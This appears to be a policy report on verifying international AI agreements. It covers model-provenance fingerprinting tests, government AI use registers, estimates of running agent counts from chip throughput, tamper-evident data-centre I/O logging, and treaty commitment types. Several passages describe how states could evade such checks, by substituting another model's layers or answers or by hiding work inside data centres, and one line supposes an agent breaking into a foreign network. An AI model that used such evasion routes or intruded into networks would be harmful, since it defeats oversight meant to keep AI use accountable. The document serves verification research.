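Training begins with random weights. Developers who start separately draw different weights, and traces of each draw survive in the finished models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for these traces. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the tests are meant to reject, is that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. This is false for a model and its fine-tuned version, and for two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. It is true for two models that had separate random starts, even if they were trained on identical data.

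Each layer of a model contains thousands of *hidden units*, small calculations whose results feed into later ones. Their order is arbitrary, so if an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Every order is equally likely at the start of training because the starting weights are random, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. Training was therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the model as the original.

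This lets the tester make comparison models without training new ones. The tester measures how similar model A is to model B, then shuffles A's units 99 times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If A and B are independent, A's original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity of the 100 measurements. The *p-value* is the probability that independent models would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so if the original order does give the highest similarity, the p-value is 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. This is not the probability that the two models are independent, which also depends on how common related models are among those tested.

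A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues use a shortcut. A computer pairs the hidden units of A with those of B so that the overall similarity is as high as possible. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in independent models the pairing is random. The test statistic is the correlation between the pairing and the original order, which is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for independent ones. With only ten units, a random pairing would reproduce the order perfectly once in 10! ≈ 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, and the tester combines the p-values from all the layers, so the final p-value can be far smaller.

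The 21 models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The shortcut gave every related pair a p-value below 10^-307, close to the smallest positive number a computer normally handles. Four unrelated models, compared with Llama 2, gave values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that the leaked model miqu descends from Llama 2. Only low-precision versions of miqu had leaked, so the test worked despite both compression and Mistral's further training.

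This version of the test works only if both models have the same design and keep their units in the original order. Another version, which needs neither condition, uses two grids of weights in each layer whose rows must be in the same order for the layer to work. The tester pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each grid's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree in related models, even if the units have been reordered, but should agree only by chance in independent ones.

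The second version gives no exact p-value, but its results for the 141 independent pairs are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. They also found weights that a hybrid model, StripedHyena, shares with Mistral 7B.

The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts to see whether similar training alone could cause a false alarm. They ran four tests at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, fell below the common threshold of 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one such result (16 × 0.05 = 0.8).

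The tests can show that two models are related, but not whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. They also treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. For example, DeepSeek's 2025 model that began with Llama's weights and learned from R1's answers would count as a relative of Llama but not of R1. The same limit applies to the distillation allegations of 2026.

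### Fingerprints from weights and activations

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests descent more directly. It strings all of a model's weights into one long list and measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ten models derived from the first LLaMA scored at least 0.995 against it, while four independent models scored below 0.02.

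The list depends on the arbitrary order of the units, so Zeng and colleagues also multiply certain grids of weights together to cancel out the order. On this second measure, the ten derivatives scored at least 0.91 and the independent models about 0.03 or less.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' *activations*, the numbers that a layer produces as it processes text. It feeds the same 200 text samples to both models. For each model, it builds a 200-by-200 table of how similar the activations are for every pair of samples, then calculates how closely the two tables match. The tables are the same size for any model, so the test can compare models of different sizes. The result is a score between 0 and 1 with no p-value, so users have to choose a cut-off.

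Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on models that developers had altered in various ways:

| Change | Weight fingerprint (HuRef) | Activation fingerprint (REEF) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Cutting 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion, then retraining | 0.35 | 0.97 |
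| Merging the weights of three models | 1.00 for each parent | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Training to match the outputs of two unrelated models | 0.25 and 0.10 | 0.67 and 0.62 |

Activations look like the better fingerprint here, particularly since unrelated models averaged only 0.22 in the same layer, but later work is less favourable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested REEF on the base and chat versions of a model from each of seven families. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, and none scored below 0.5. The paper's explanation is that independently trained models can come to represent text in similar ways.

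The scores of 0.67 and 0.62 in the last row are lower than the average for unrelated models in those figures, so they are poor evidence that REEF can detect when a model was trained on another's outputs. The method may be more useful for drawing up a shortlist of possible parents. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 34 models, it ranked the right parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21.

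### Comparing answers

An outsider often can't access a model's weights or activations but can query it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases its test on the observation that a fine-tuned model still tends to answer like its parent. The tester gives both models the same random snippets of text and counts how often both produce the same next token. Snippets with an obvious continuation are useless, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

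Unrelated models also agree some of the time, and the tester needs to know how often. Nikolić and colleagues therefore ask the same questions of *control models*, which have no family connection to the suspect. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than with a given control. Suppose that, over 3,000 snippets, the suspect gives the same token as the supposed parent 50% of the time and the same token as the closest control 40% of the time:

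- Standard error of the difference: √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0128
- 0.10 ÷ 0.0128 ≈ 7.8 standard errors, so the p-value is far below one in a billion

If the control had agreed 49% of the time, the p-value would be about 0.22 and the tester could conclude nothing. The supposed parent has to beat every control, and the threshold gets stricter with more controls. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005.

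Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 snippets, 90–95% of the links they reported were right (the test's *precision*), and they found 80–90% of the real links (its *recall*). On the larger of their two collections, increasing the number of snippets from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A more sensitive test also detects more resemblances that have causes other than descent, such as similar training data.

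The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. A tester examining a secret military model might struggle to find suitable controls, since similar models are likely to be secret too. The models tested also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models states would most want to declare have.

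Several newer methods build on this one or require different access. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible parents, which should suit merged models better than a single verdict. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text answers from the suspect, but it requires the parent's next-token scores, which a model uses to choose each token. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact p-values from the suspect's outputs, but the tester needs the parent's training data. A determined developer may be able to defeat some of these tests, and Nikolić and colleagues and *Stemma* largely leave deliberate evasion out of scope.

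Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, try to draw the whole family tree of models. They borrow a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They ask a model to complete each of 128 prompts 32 times, for a total of 4,096 short queries. Models that produce similar mixtures of continuations end up close together on the tree.

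The method, applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, mostly recovered the known families. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree matched the developers' account exactly. With prompts about programming instead of mathematics, the branches were still right but the root was in the wrong place. The method only partly separated the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, probably because their developers had used versions of the same web data. The paper gives no overall error rate for family membership, so the tree is more useful for choosing which models to investigate than as evidence in a dispute.

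Some tests check the narrower question of whether two models are the same, rather than whether they are related. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares repeated answers from an online service with answers from the model it claims to run. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution. Using about ten answers per prompt, the recommended test detected changes such as quantisation with a median success rate of 77%. In 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed the test.

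*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of AI models and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from the official version. It warns that passing doesn't guarantee that two models are the same, because the test covers only the questions asked. A fine-tuned version of a declared model could fail this test against its parent, so a failure doesn't show that two models are unrelated.

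### A thousand unrelated models

Even a small error rate causes trouble when inspectors test many models. Suppose they compare 1,000 unrelated models with one family, using a test with a 1% false-alarm rate. They should expect to assign about 10 of them to the family wrongly. Suppose the collection also contains 20 real relatives, of which the test finds 90%:

- Real relatives found: 20 × 0.90 = 18
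- False alarms: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Share of reported links that are wrong: 10 ÷ 28 ≈ 36%

If the inspectors ran the same test separately against 20 families, the 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 200 false links. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would also fall in such a collection. In their larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so there were many real links to find and relatively few chances for false ones.

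Under a type rule, a false link would give a harmless model the rating of a powerful one. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. In the exact weight test, related pairs have such small p-values that the test would still have found all 69 with a threshold of one in a billion. At that threshold, the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 unrelated models would be about one in a million, assuming that training met the test's conditions.

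Stricter thresholds help less with tests based on answers, because many of their errors come from real resemblance between unrelated models. A better approach would be to use such a test for screening and then examine the weights of the 28 models it flagged. The owner of a wrongly flagged model would have good reason to agree to the second test if it didn't require handing the weights to a rival.

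### What a rival would learn

The tests differ greatly in what the two owners would have to disclose:

| Method | Owner of the suspected derivative | Owner of the suspected parent |
|---|---|---|
| Independence test on weights | Weights | Weights |
| Activation fingerprint | Activations for 200 samples | Activations for the same samples |
| Answers compared with controls | About 3,000 one-token answers | About 3,000 one-token answers |
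| Family tree from answers | About 4,096 short answers | About 4,096 short answers |
| *Stemma* | Text answers | Next-token scores |
| Palimpsestic test | Text or answers | Training data |
| Equality test | Repeated answers | Repeated answers |

If the parent is an open-weight model, everything in the right-hand column except the training data is already available. Checking whether a ministry's secret model descends from Llama therefore requires disclosure only from the ministry. A suspected theft is harder to prove because the victim would have to expose its own model.

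Owners might not have to disclose as much as the table suggests. When Zhu and colleagues ran their second test on single layers, one layer was often enough for an overwhelming result, and a rival could not run a model from one layer out of 32. The activation fingerprint requires even less disclosure because its calculation uses only the 200-by-200 tables, which contain 40,000 numbers each, compared with billions of weights in the model. Answers to a few thousand random snippets reveal little about what a model can do, although an army may object to any outside questions.

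However, partial disclosure makes cheating easier. An owner could supply a layer, a table or a set of answers from some other model, and the rival would be unable to tell.

A neutral body could solve this problem by running the tests itself and announcing only the results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could trace the origins of open-weight models in this way. For secret models, the auditor would need to hold both sides' weights, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. If both parties trusted a sealed computer, they could instead load the weights onto it, run software that both had inspected, output only a single p-value and then destroy the storage.

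The result can also be damaging, because showing that two countries' secret models are related would expose a theft. A government that knew it held stolen weights would probably refuse to take part.

Cryptography offers a way to keep the weights at home. In the scheme that Zeng and colleagues propose:

1. The owner publishes a *commitment* to the weights. Like the hashed entries in a custody list, it hides its contents but prevents the owner from changing them later.
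2. The owner calculates the model's fingerprint, using weights from its last two layers.
3. The owner publishes the fingerprint with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check that the calculation was correct and used the committed weights, without learning what they are.

Zeng and colleagues worried that even the fingerprint's raw numbers might reveal the model's size or other properties, so they feed them into an image generator that produces a picture of a dog. Related models produce similar pictures. For governments that want a numerical measure of similarity, an owner can also prove how similar its secret model is to an open-weight one, because the open-weight model is public. The scheme does not offer this comparison between two secret models.

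The proof is only as reliable as the fingerprint it uses, which weakened considerably after long fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' trials. The proof also covers only the weights that the owner committed to. A state could commit to a harmless model and use a different one, so its rivals would still need to check what its data centres were running.

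## Counting deployments and running instances

Comparing two models' weights shows how they are related but not how they are used. A declaration could instead count models in use, either by deployment or by running instance (a single session or agent). Several governments already keep registers of deployments, and their experience shows what a rival could and could not learn from such a count.

### Three government registers

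China's internet regulator counts services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026. They had also registered 955 applications and functions with the regulator's local offices. An application belongs on this second list if it calls an already filed model, for example through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The application must show its users the model's name and number, so anyone can trace it to an entry in the register.

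Registrations are growing faster than filings. At the end of June there were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Over the next four months, filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%. Neither total equals the number of models developed or of companies in the business, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

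The US government counts its own uses of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to further its work. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total includes projects that haven't started operating and others that have ended. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number in pilot or full use at 1,818, about half the total.

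The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. OMB also lets agencies report collectively on 20 common uses of commercial software, including drafting documents and generating code, because it considers individual reports on all of them "impracticable". A department where thousands of people write code with AI may therefore report that use in a single line.

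A change in reporting rules can alter the total as much as a change in use. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that there had been no major change in what the agency did with AI. She attributed the rise to new reporting requirements and feedback on the previous year's list. NASA's 407 extra entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide growth that FedScoop reported.

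Even that growth figure varies by source. Government Executive gives 105%, starting from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a starting total of about 2,100. Brookings also found that agencies were sometimes unsure what to report, and that some entries had no permanent identifier. Without one, a reader can't tell a new project from a renamed one.

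An annual list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, and its chief AI officer later spoke of 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI said it would include the additional approvals in its next inventory. Nothing suggests deception, but a rival who relied on the January list would have known of little more than a third of the approved uses.

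Restricting the list to important uses wouldn't remove the problem, because someone has to define "important". The Biden administration flagged uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration flags those that are the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

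The European Union is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems in fields such as recruitment, education and policing, separate from its list of general-purpose models. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 71*, companies enter the systems they provide and public bodies enter the systems they use. A public body selects a system and registers its own use of it, according to the copy of the original Act on SpringLex. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section. A company whose system works in one of the listed fields must register it even if the company decides it is not high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

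The database has no meaningful total yet. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Registration seems to have been postponed to the second half of 2027 as well. However, lawmakers left the separate article on registration unchanged, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, so the duty may have begun in August 2026. The European Commission's *Deployments*, which appears to be a test version of the database, contains 22 dummy entries. One invented system, VisionAI 3000, is listed under at least six deployers, so a single system can produce as many entries as it has public deployers.

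| Register | What one entry means | Latest total | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A filed service, or an application that calls one | 1,245 services and 955 applications | Services that cannot influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| United States | A use of AI by a civilian federal agency | 3,611 | Defence, intelligence and most research |
| European Union | A high-risk system, or a public body's use of one | None yet | Private organisations' uses |

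### One model, many entries or none

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single Anthropic model, which the company released with two levels of safeguards. A count of base models gives one. Suppose that in some country 12 companies build public applications on Fable, five ministries each use Fable for three tasks, and one ministry uses Mythos for one task:

- Under the Chinese rule, there are 2 services + 12 applications = 14 entries.
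- Under the American rule, there are (5 × 3) + 1 = 16 entries, assuming that none of the tasks qualifies for collective reporting.

If another 100 companies built applications on Fable, the first total would rise to 114 while the model stayed the same. This already happens in the American inventory, where Government Executive found 102 entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that used Claude.

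Whether Fable and Mythos should count as one model or two depends on whose abilities the declaration describes. If it describes customers' abilities, it is better to count two, because the safeguards determine what help customers can get. A rival assessing the developer's own government would do better to count one, since that government might obtain the model without safeguards. A type rule would give both versions the same rating. The declaration could then list one model with two kinds of access and record who has each.

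Some uses that matter to a rival would produce no entry, such as a developer running thousands of agents to write training code for its next model. That developer isn't a US agency or offering a service to the Chinese public. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research concluding that the EU's AI Act does apply to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out in much detail what the Act's duties would mean for a model that is already running.

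An entry also doesn't show how much people use a system. Federal purchasing deals had brought AI tools to more than 3.4 million users across the US government by May, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. That is more than 900 users for each entry in the inventory, though the two figures may cover different agencies. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a second spreadsheet of estimated software licences, which better indicates scale. A count of running instances would measure scale more directly.

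### How one replica serves many sessions

A model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, the chips in a replica must read the model's weights from memory, and for a single session this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore group sessions into a *batch*, so that the chips can read the weights once and use them to write the next token in every session. Each session also needs its own working memory, called a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the text.

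The hypothetical developer from earlier had 400 replicas serving 50 sessions each, or 20,000 running instances. If it doubled the batch size, it would have 40,000 instances on the same replicas, though each instance would run somewhat more slowly.

Agents complicate the count because one agent can divide a job among helpers, each with its own session. If every job involved a lead agent and nine helpers, the 20,000 sessions would be 20,000 agents working on 2,000 jobs. The developer could truthfully declare 400, 2,000 or 20,000, depending on what it counted.

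Agents also spend time waiting, for instance while tests run on a program they have written, and the replica serves other sessions in the meantime. If the parties counted only sessions producing tokens, they would leave out any agent that was waiting. Counting every unfinished agent could give a total far higher than the chips could serve at once.

### From chips to agents

The number of agents a state could run follows from three quantities. *F* is the number of chips, *T* is the number of tokens per second that each chip produces for all its sessions together, and *r* is the number of tokens per second that each agent uses. The chips produce F × T tokens per second, and N agents use N × r. At full capacity the two are equal:

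N × r = F × T, so N = F × T / r

With 100,000 chips and T = 1,000:

- The chips produce 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million tokens per second.
- If r = 50, they can run 100 million ÷ 50 = 2 million agents.
- If r = 100, they can run 100 million ÷ 100 = 1 million agents.

The hardware and the total amount of text are the same in both cases, but in the second case each agent works twice as fast.

DeepSeek has published measured values for T and r. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models produced 168 billion tokens on an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

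- 168 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.94 million tokens per second
- 1.94 million ÷ (227 × 8 chips) ≈ 1,070 tokens per second per chip
- 1.94 million ÷ 21 ≈ 93,000 sessions at a time, or about 51 per chip

At that rate, 100,000 chips would serve about 5 million sessions. But T depends on which chips the calculation includes. DeepSeek used some servers only to process users' prompts, and the servers that generated the answers averaged about 1,850 tokens per second per chip. Applying that higher figure to all 100,000 chips would overestimate the number of sessions by more than 70%.

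T and r also affect each other, mainly through the batch size. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each on two H100 chips. Together the chips have 160 gigabytes of memory and can read about 6,700 gigabytes per second. Suppose the KV cache needs 0.33 gigabytes for every 1,000 tokens in a session, which is about right for a Llama model of this size. For a batch of 32 sessions with 2,000 tokens each:

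- The chips read 70 + (32 × 0.66) ≈ 91 gigabytes to write one token in every session.
- 91 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 0.0136 seconds, so each session gets about 74 tokens per second.
- 32 × 74 ÷ 2 chips ≈ 1,180 tokens per second per chip

The same calculation for other batches gives very different totals:

| Sessions per replica | Tokens in each session | r | T | N on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 95 | 47 | 50,000 |
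| 32 | 2,000 | 74 | 1,180 | 1.6 million |
| 128 | 2,000 | 43 | 2,780 | 6.4 million |
| 13 | 20,000 | 43 | 280 | 650,000 |

Memory speed sets these upper limits, and real servers lose time in other ways. The last row shows the effect of longer sessions, such as when a model reasons at length before answering. Only 13 sessions of 20,000 tokens fit in the two chips' memory, so N falls to about a tenth, even though each agent works as fast as in the row above.

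Larger models reduce N too. A model ten times the size would need about 20 chips per replica, so 100,000 chips running a batch of 32 sessions on each replica would handle 160,000 sessions instead of 1.6 million. The number of active parameters also affects T. DeepSeek's models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token, which helps explain their high T.

Longer reasoning also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes in a given time. At 50 tokens per second, an agent takes 200 seconds to finish a task that needs 10,000 tokens, and about 33 minutes if it reasons for 100,000. Two million such agents would complete 10,000 tasks per second with the shorter reasoning and 1,000 with the longer. The count would be 2 million agents in both cases, though the longer reasoning might produce much better answers.

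### Agent numbers so far

Anthropic has reported that its most-used internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its chips. Its central estimate was in the millions, with a range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions.

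Adding these numbers together or ranking them would be misleading because they measure different things. Anthropic's covers one platform within one company, METR's covers a single test, and Epoch AI's describes what OpenAI's chips could do rather than what they were doing. A digital worker is also a different unit from an agent, because estimating the number of digital workers requires an assumption about how much computing would match one person's work.

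Even converting the reported counts into chips is hard. At T = 1,000 and r = 50, each chip serves 20 agents, so Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 1,500 chips. With the larger model above, at 32 sessions per 20 chips, the same agents would need almost 19,000. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation would need between 60 and 750 chips on the same assumptions. An outsider watching a large data centre's power supply would be unlikely to notice the evaluation.

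### Checking an instance count

An inspector who arrives on Tuesday can't count the agents that were running at noon on Monday. Checking a declared number would require records that the operator could not alter afterwards.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose making such records by tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspectors, who would record when each one arrived. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the model and check the result without showing anyone the contents.

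The design does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors. Another part of the device rewrites certain packet fields and changes packet timing, both of which an operator could otherwise use to send out hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they want the design to work for data centres with 100,000 or more chips.

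The inspectors would not have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example:

- If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks find one with probability 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.
- If 0.001% are false, the same number of checks succeeds only about 3% of the time.

The chance of catching false records depends on their share of all records, not on total traffic, so the method suits very large data centres. If 2 million agents generated equal numbers of records, the method would probably catch a state that falsified the records of 2,000 agents, but probably not one that falsified the records of 20. An error of 20 agents would hardly matter in a national total.

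Storage would be a burden but not a prohibitive one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that services that send answers to users token by token add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. If 2 million agents each sent out 50 tokens per second this way:

- 100 million tokens × 200 bytes = 20 gigabytes per second
- 20 gigabytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 petabytes per day

The operator would have to keep this data for as long as the agreement required, though packaging is repetitive and should compress well.

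A more serious difficulty is that the taps record only what crosses the data centre's boundary. Agents working inside it, for example on improving a training method, could run for a month and send out a single page of results. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device limits the export of results but not the hidden work. They plan to describe further taps on the links between chips. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the site, and it doesn't cover data centres inspectors don't know about.

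Even complete traffic records would not directly show the number of agents. An agent that takes 100 steps may appear as 100 separate requests, and ten agents that share a customer account may look like one busy user. Inspectors could establish how many tokens the data centre produced far more easily than how many agents produced them. In the formula, they could check F × T but would have to rely on the operator for r.

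One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have inspectors re-run samples of the declared work and use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing a site could have done. This method checks computing and covers agents only as part of a declared workload. The study also focuses on uses of thousands of chips for months at a time. At 20 agents per chip, a fleet of 20,000 agents would need only 1,000 chips and could fall below that scale.

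*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also predicts that states could get around its technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner. Many employees would know roughly how many agents their company runs, so they could probably expose it if it declared only a tenth of them. But few would notice an error of 10%.

Ansari is more pessimistic about states. *Beyond Training* classifies 20 ways to monitor running models, verify claims about them or enforce rules on them. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could, for example, lie about which model it was using. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second rater who checked seven of the 20 for readiness agreed exactly on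 five.

### Is an instance ceiling just a limit on chips?

Critics of counting agents can argue that if N = F × T / r, a ceiling on N amounts to a ceiling on F, and chips are easier to count than agents. With T fixed at 1,000 and r at 50, a ceiling of 1 million agents is exactly equivalent to a ceiling of 50,000 chips.

But the owner of the chips can change r. With 100,000 chips, it could meet the ceiling without giving up any of them by running 1 million agents at 100 tokens per second instead of 2 million at 50. If T stayed the same, its agents would produce as much text as before, but higher speed usually reduces total output somewhat. In the earlier table, moving from 128 sessions per replica to 32 makes each agent about 70% faster but cuts total output by more than half. The ceiling would therefore have some effect, but much less than one would expect from the number alone.

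A limit on chips restricts the number of agents just as imprecisely. In the table, the same 100,000 chips served anywhere from 50,000 to 6.4 million sessions. The critics are right that computing capacity is the better thing to limit and check, but wrong if they mean that a limit on chips is interchangeable with a limit on agents.

Supporters of an instance count can reply that a chip total hides what the chips are doing. Suppose two states have 100,000 chips each, and every chip can run 20 agents. State A uses 90% of its chips to serve customers and 10% for agents that do AI research, while state B does the reverse:

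- State A has 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 research agents.
- State B has 90,000 × 20 = 1.8 million research agents.

A rival would want to know about this difference, and a chip count doesn't show it. But the states could report it as a share of chip-hours, 10% against 90%, without counting agents. Chip-hours also don't change when an operator adjusts its batch size. The argument about allocation is therefore a good reason to declare how a state uses its computing capacity, but only a weak one to declare instances. Either kind of declaration would need frequent updates, since an operator can switch chips from customers to research by loading a different model.

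Agent identifiers could link a running instance to whoever is responsible for it, which chip-hours can't do. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a chat session, so that anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. This might include the underlying model and the organisation responsible. Identifiers could also link a lead agent to its helpers, which would let the parties count jobs and agents separately. If an agent broke into a foreign network, investigators could use its identifier to find out who had been running it.

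Identifiers, though, are as weak a basis for a total as file names, because new ones are so easy to issue. An operator could give one agent a thousand identifiers or run a thousand agents under one. Cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are. Ansari points out that this is harder for running models than for training, because training involves a few large customers who book long jobs, while a service that runs models handles a huge number of small requests, often from other programs. The missing identifiers in the US inventory are also discouraging, since agencies had a year to label only a few thousand entries.

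Identifiers would work best for agents that deal with the outside world. If banks, websites and government offices refused requests from agents without identifiers, operators would have a reason to obtain them. An agent that does research inside its operator's data centre needs nothing from those institutions, so its operator would not have that reason to register it.

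## What a numerical commitment would need

An agent count that is 10% too low still gives a rival a fair idea of how many agents a state runs. But if the two states had agreed on a limit of 1 million agents, that 10% could be the difference between keeping the agreement and breaking it. A numerical commitment is therefore harder to check than a declaration, and how much harder depends on the kind of commitment.

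### Five kinds of promise

The most familiar numerical commitment is a ceiling on a stock, such as five base models per state. The ceiling has to hold every day, so the other side needs to be confident that there isn't a sixth model on a drive somewhere. A state that exceeds the ceiling also has to get rid of a model and convince its rival that it has done so, which is very difficult when models can be copied freely.

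A ratio ties one state's stock to another's, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for American, British and Japanese battleships at 5:5:3. Each party has to trust the other's count and accept that the items are roughly equal. When the numbers are small, one hidden item can also change the ratio substantially. If two states agree to hold three and six models, and the state with three hides another, its stock rises from half of its rival's to two thirds.

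A percentage cut needs a reliable starting figure as well, and a state that expects a cut has good reason to inflate its declaration beforehand. Suppose a state with 10 strong models makes 90 trivial derivatives in the week before the counting date:

- Declared at the start: 10 + 90 = 100
- Allowed after a 50% cut: 50
- Left after deleting 50 derivatives: 10 strong models and 40 derivatives

The state has met its target in full without giving up anything it wanted. Counting only base models would prevent this, but the totals would then be so small that percentages would hardly work. A state with three base models, for example, could not cut exactly half of them.

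A limit on events might allow each state two training runs above 10^26 FLOP a year, much as the Vienna Document limited large military exercises. The parties have to agree on when a run begins and ends, and they need some sign of it while it is under way, but nobody has to destroy anything. If the limit applied to calendar years, a state could do two runs in November and December and two more in January and February, so a rolling 12-month period would be safer. The agreement also has to limit the size of runs, or each state will make its two as large as it can. With 100,000 chips, a state could fill the year with two six-month runs of about 6×10^26 FLOP each.

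The least demanding promise is to report a number without limiting it, such as how many large runs a state completed last year. The parties still need a common definition, applied the same way every year so that the figures can be compared across years. A reporting duty doesn't restrain anyone, but completeness matters less than it does for a ceiling because an honest state loses less if the other one lies. It gives up only some secrecy, whereas under a ceiling it may have forgone training models that its rival was training in secret.

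### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to go from complying with an agreement to breaching it in a way that matters. The term is best known from the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, where it meant the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration said the 2015 deal had lengthened that time from two or three months to at least a year. A longer breakout time gives the other parties a better chance of noticing and responding.

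For a new base model, breakout time depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations per second:

- 100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Other ways of getting a forbidden model are much quicker:

| What the state does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Trains a new model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 29 days |
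| Fine-tunes an existing model with 10^24 FLOP on the same chips | 7 hours |
| Copies a finished model of about a terabyte | 14 minutes |

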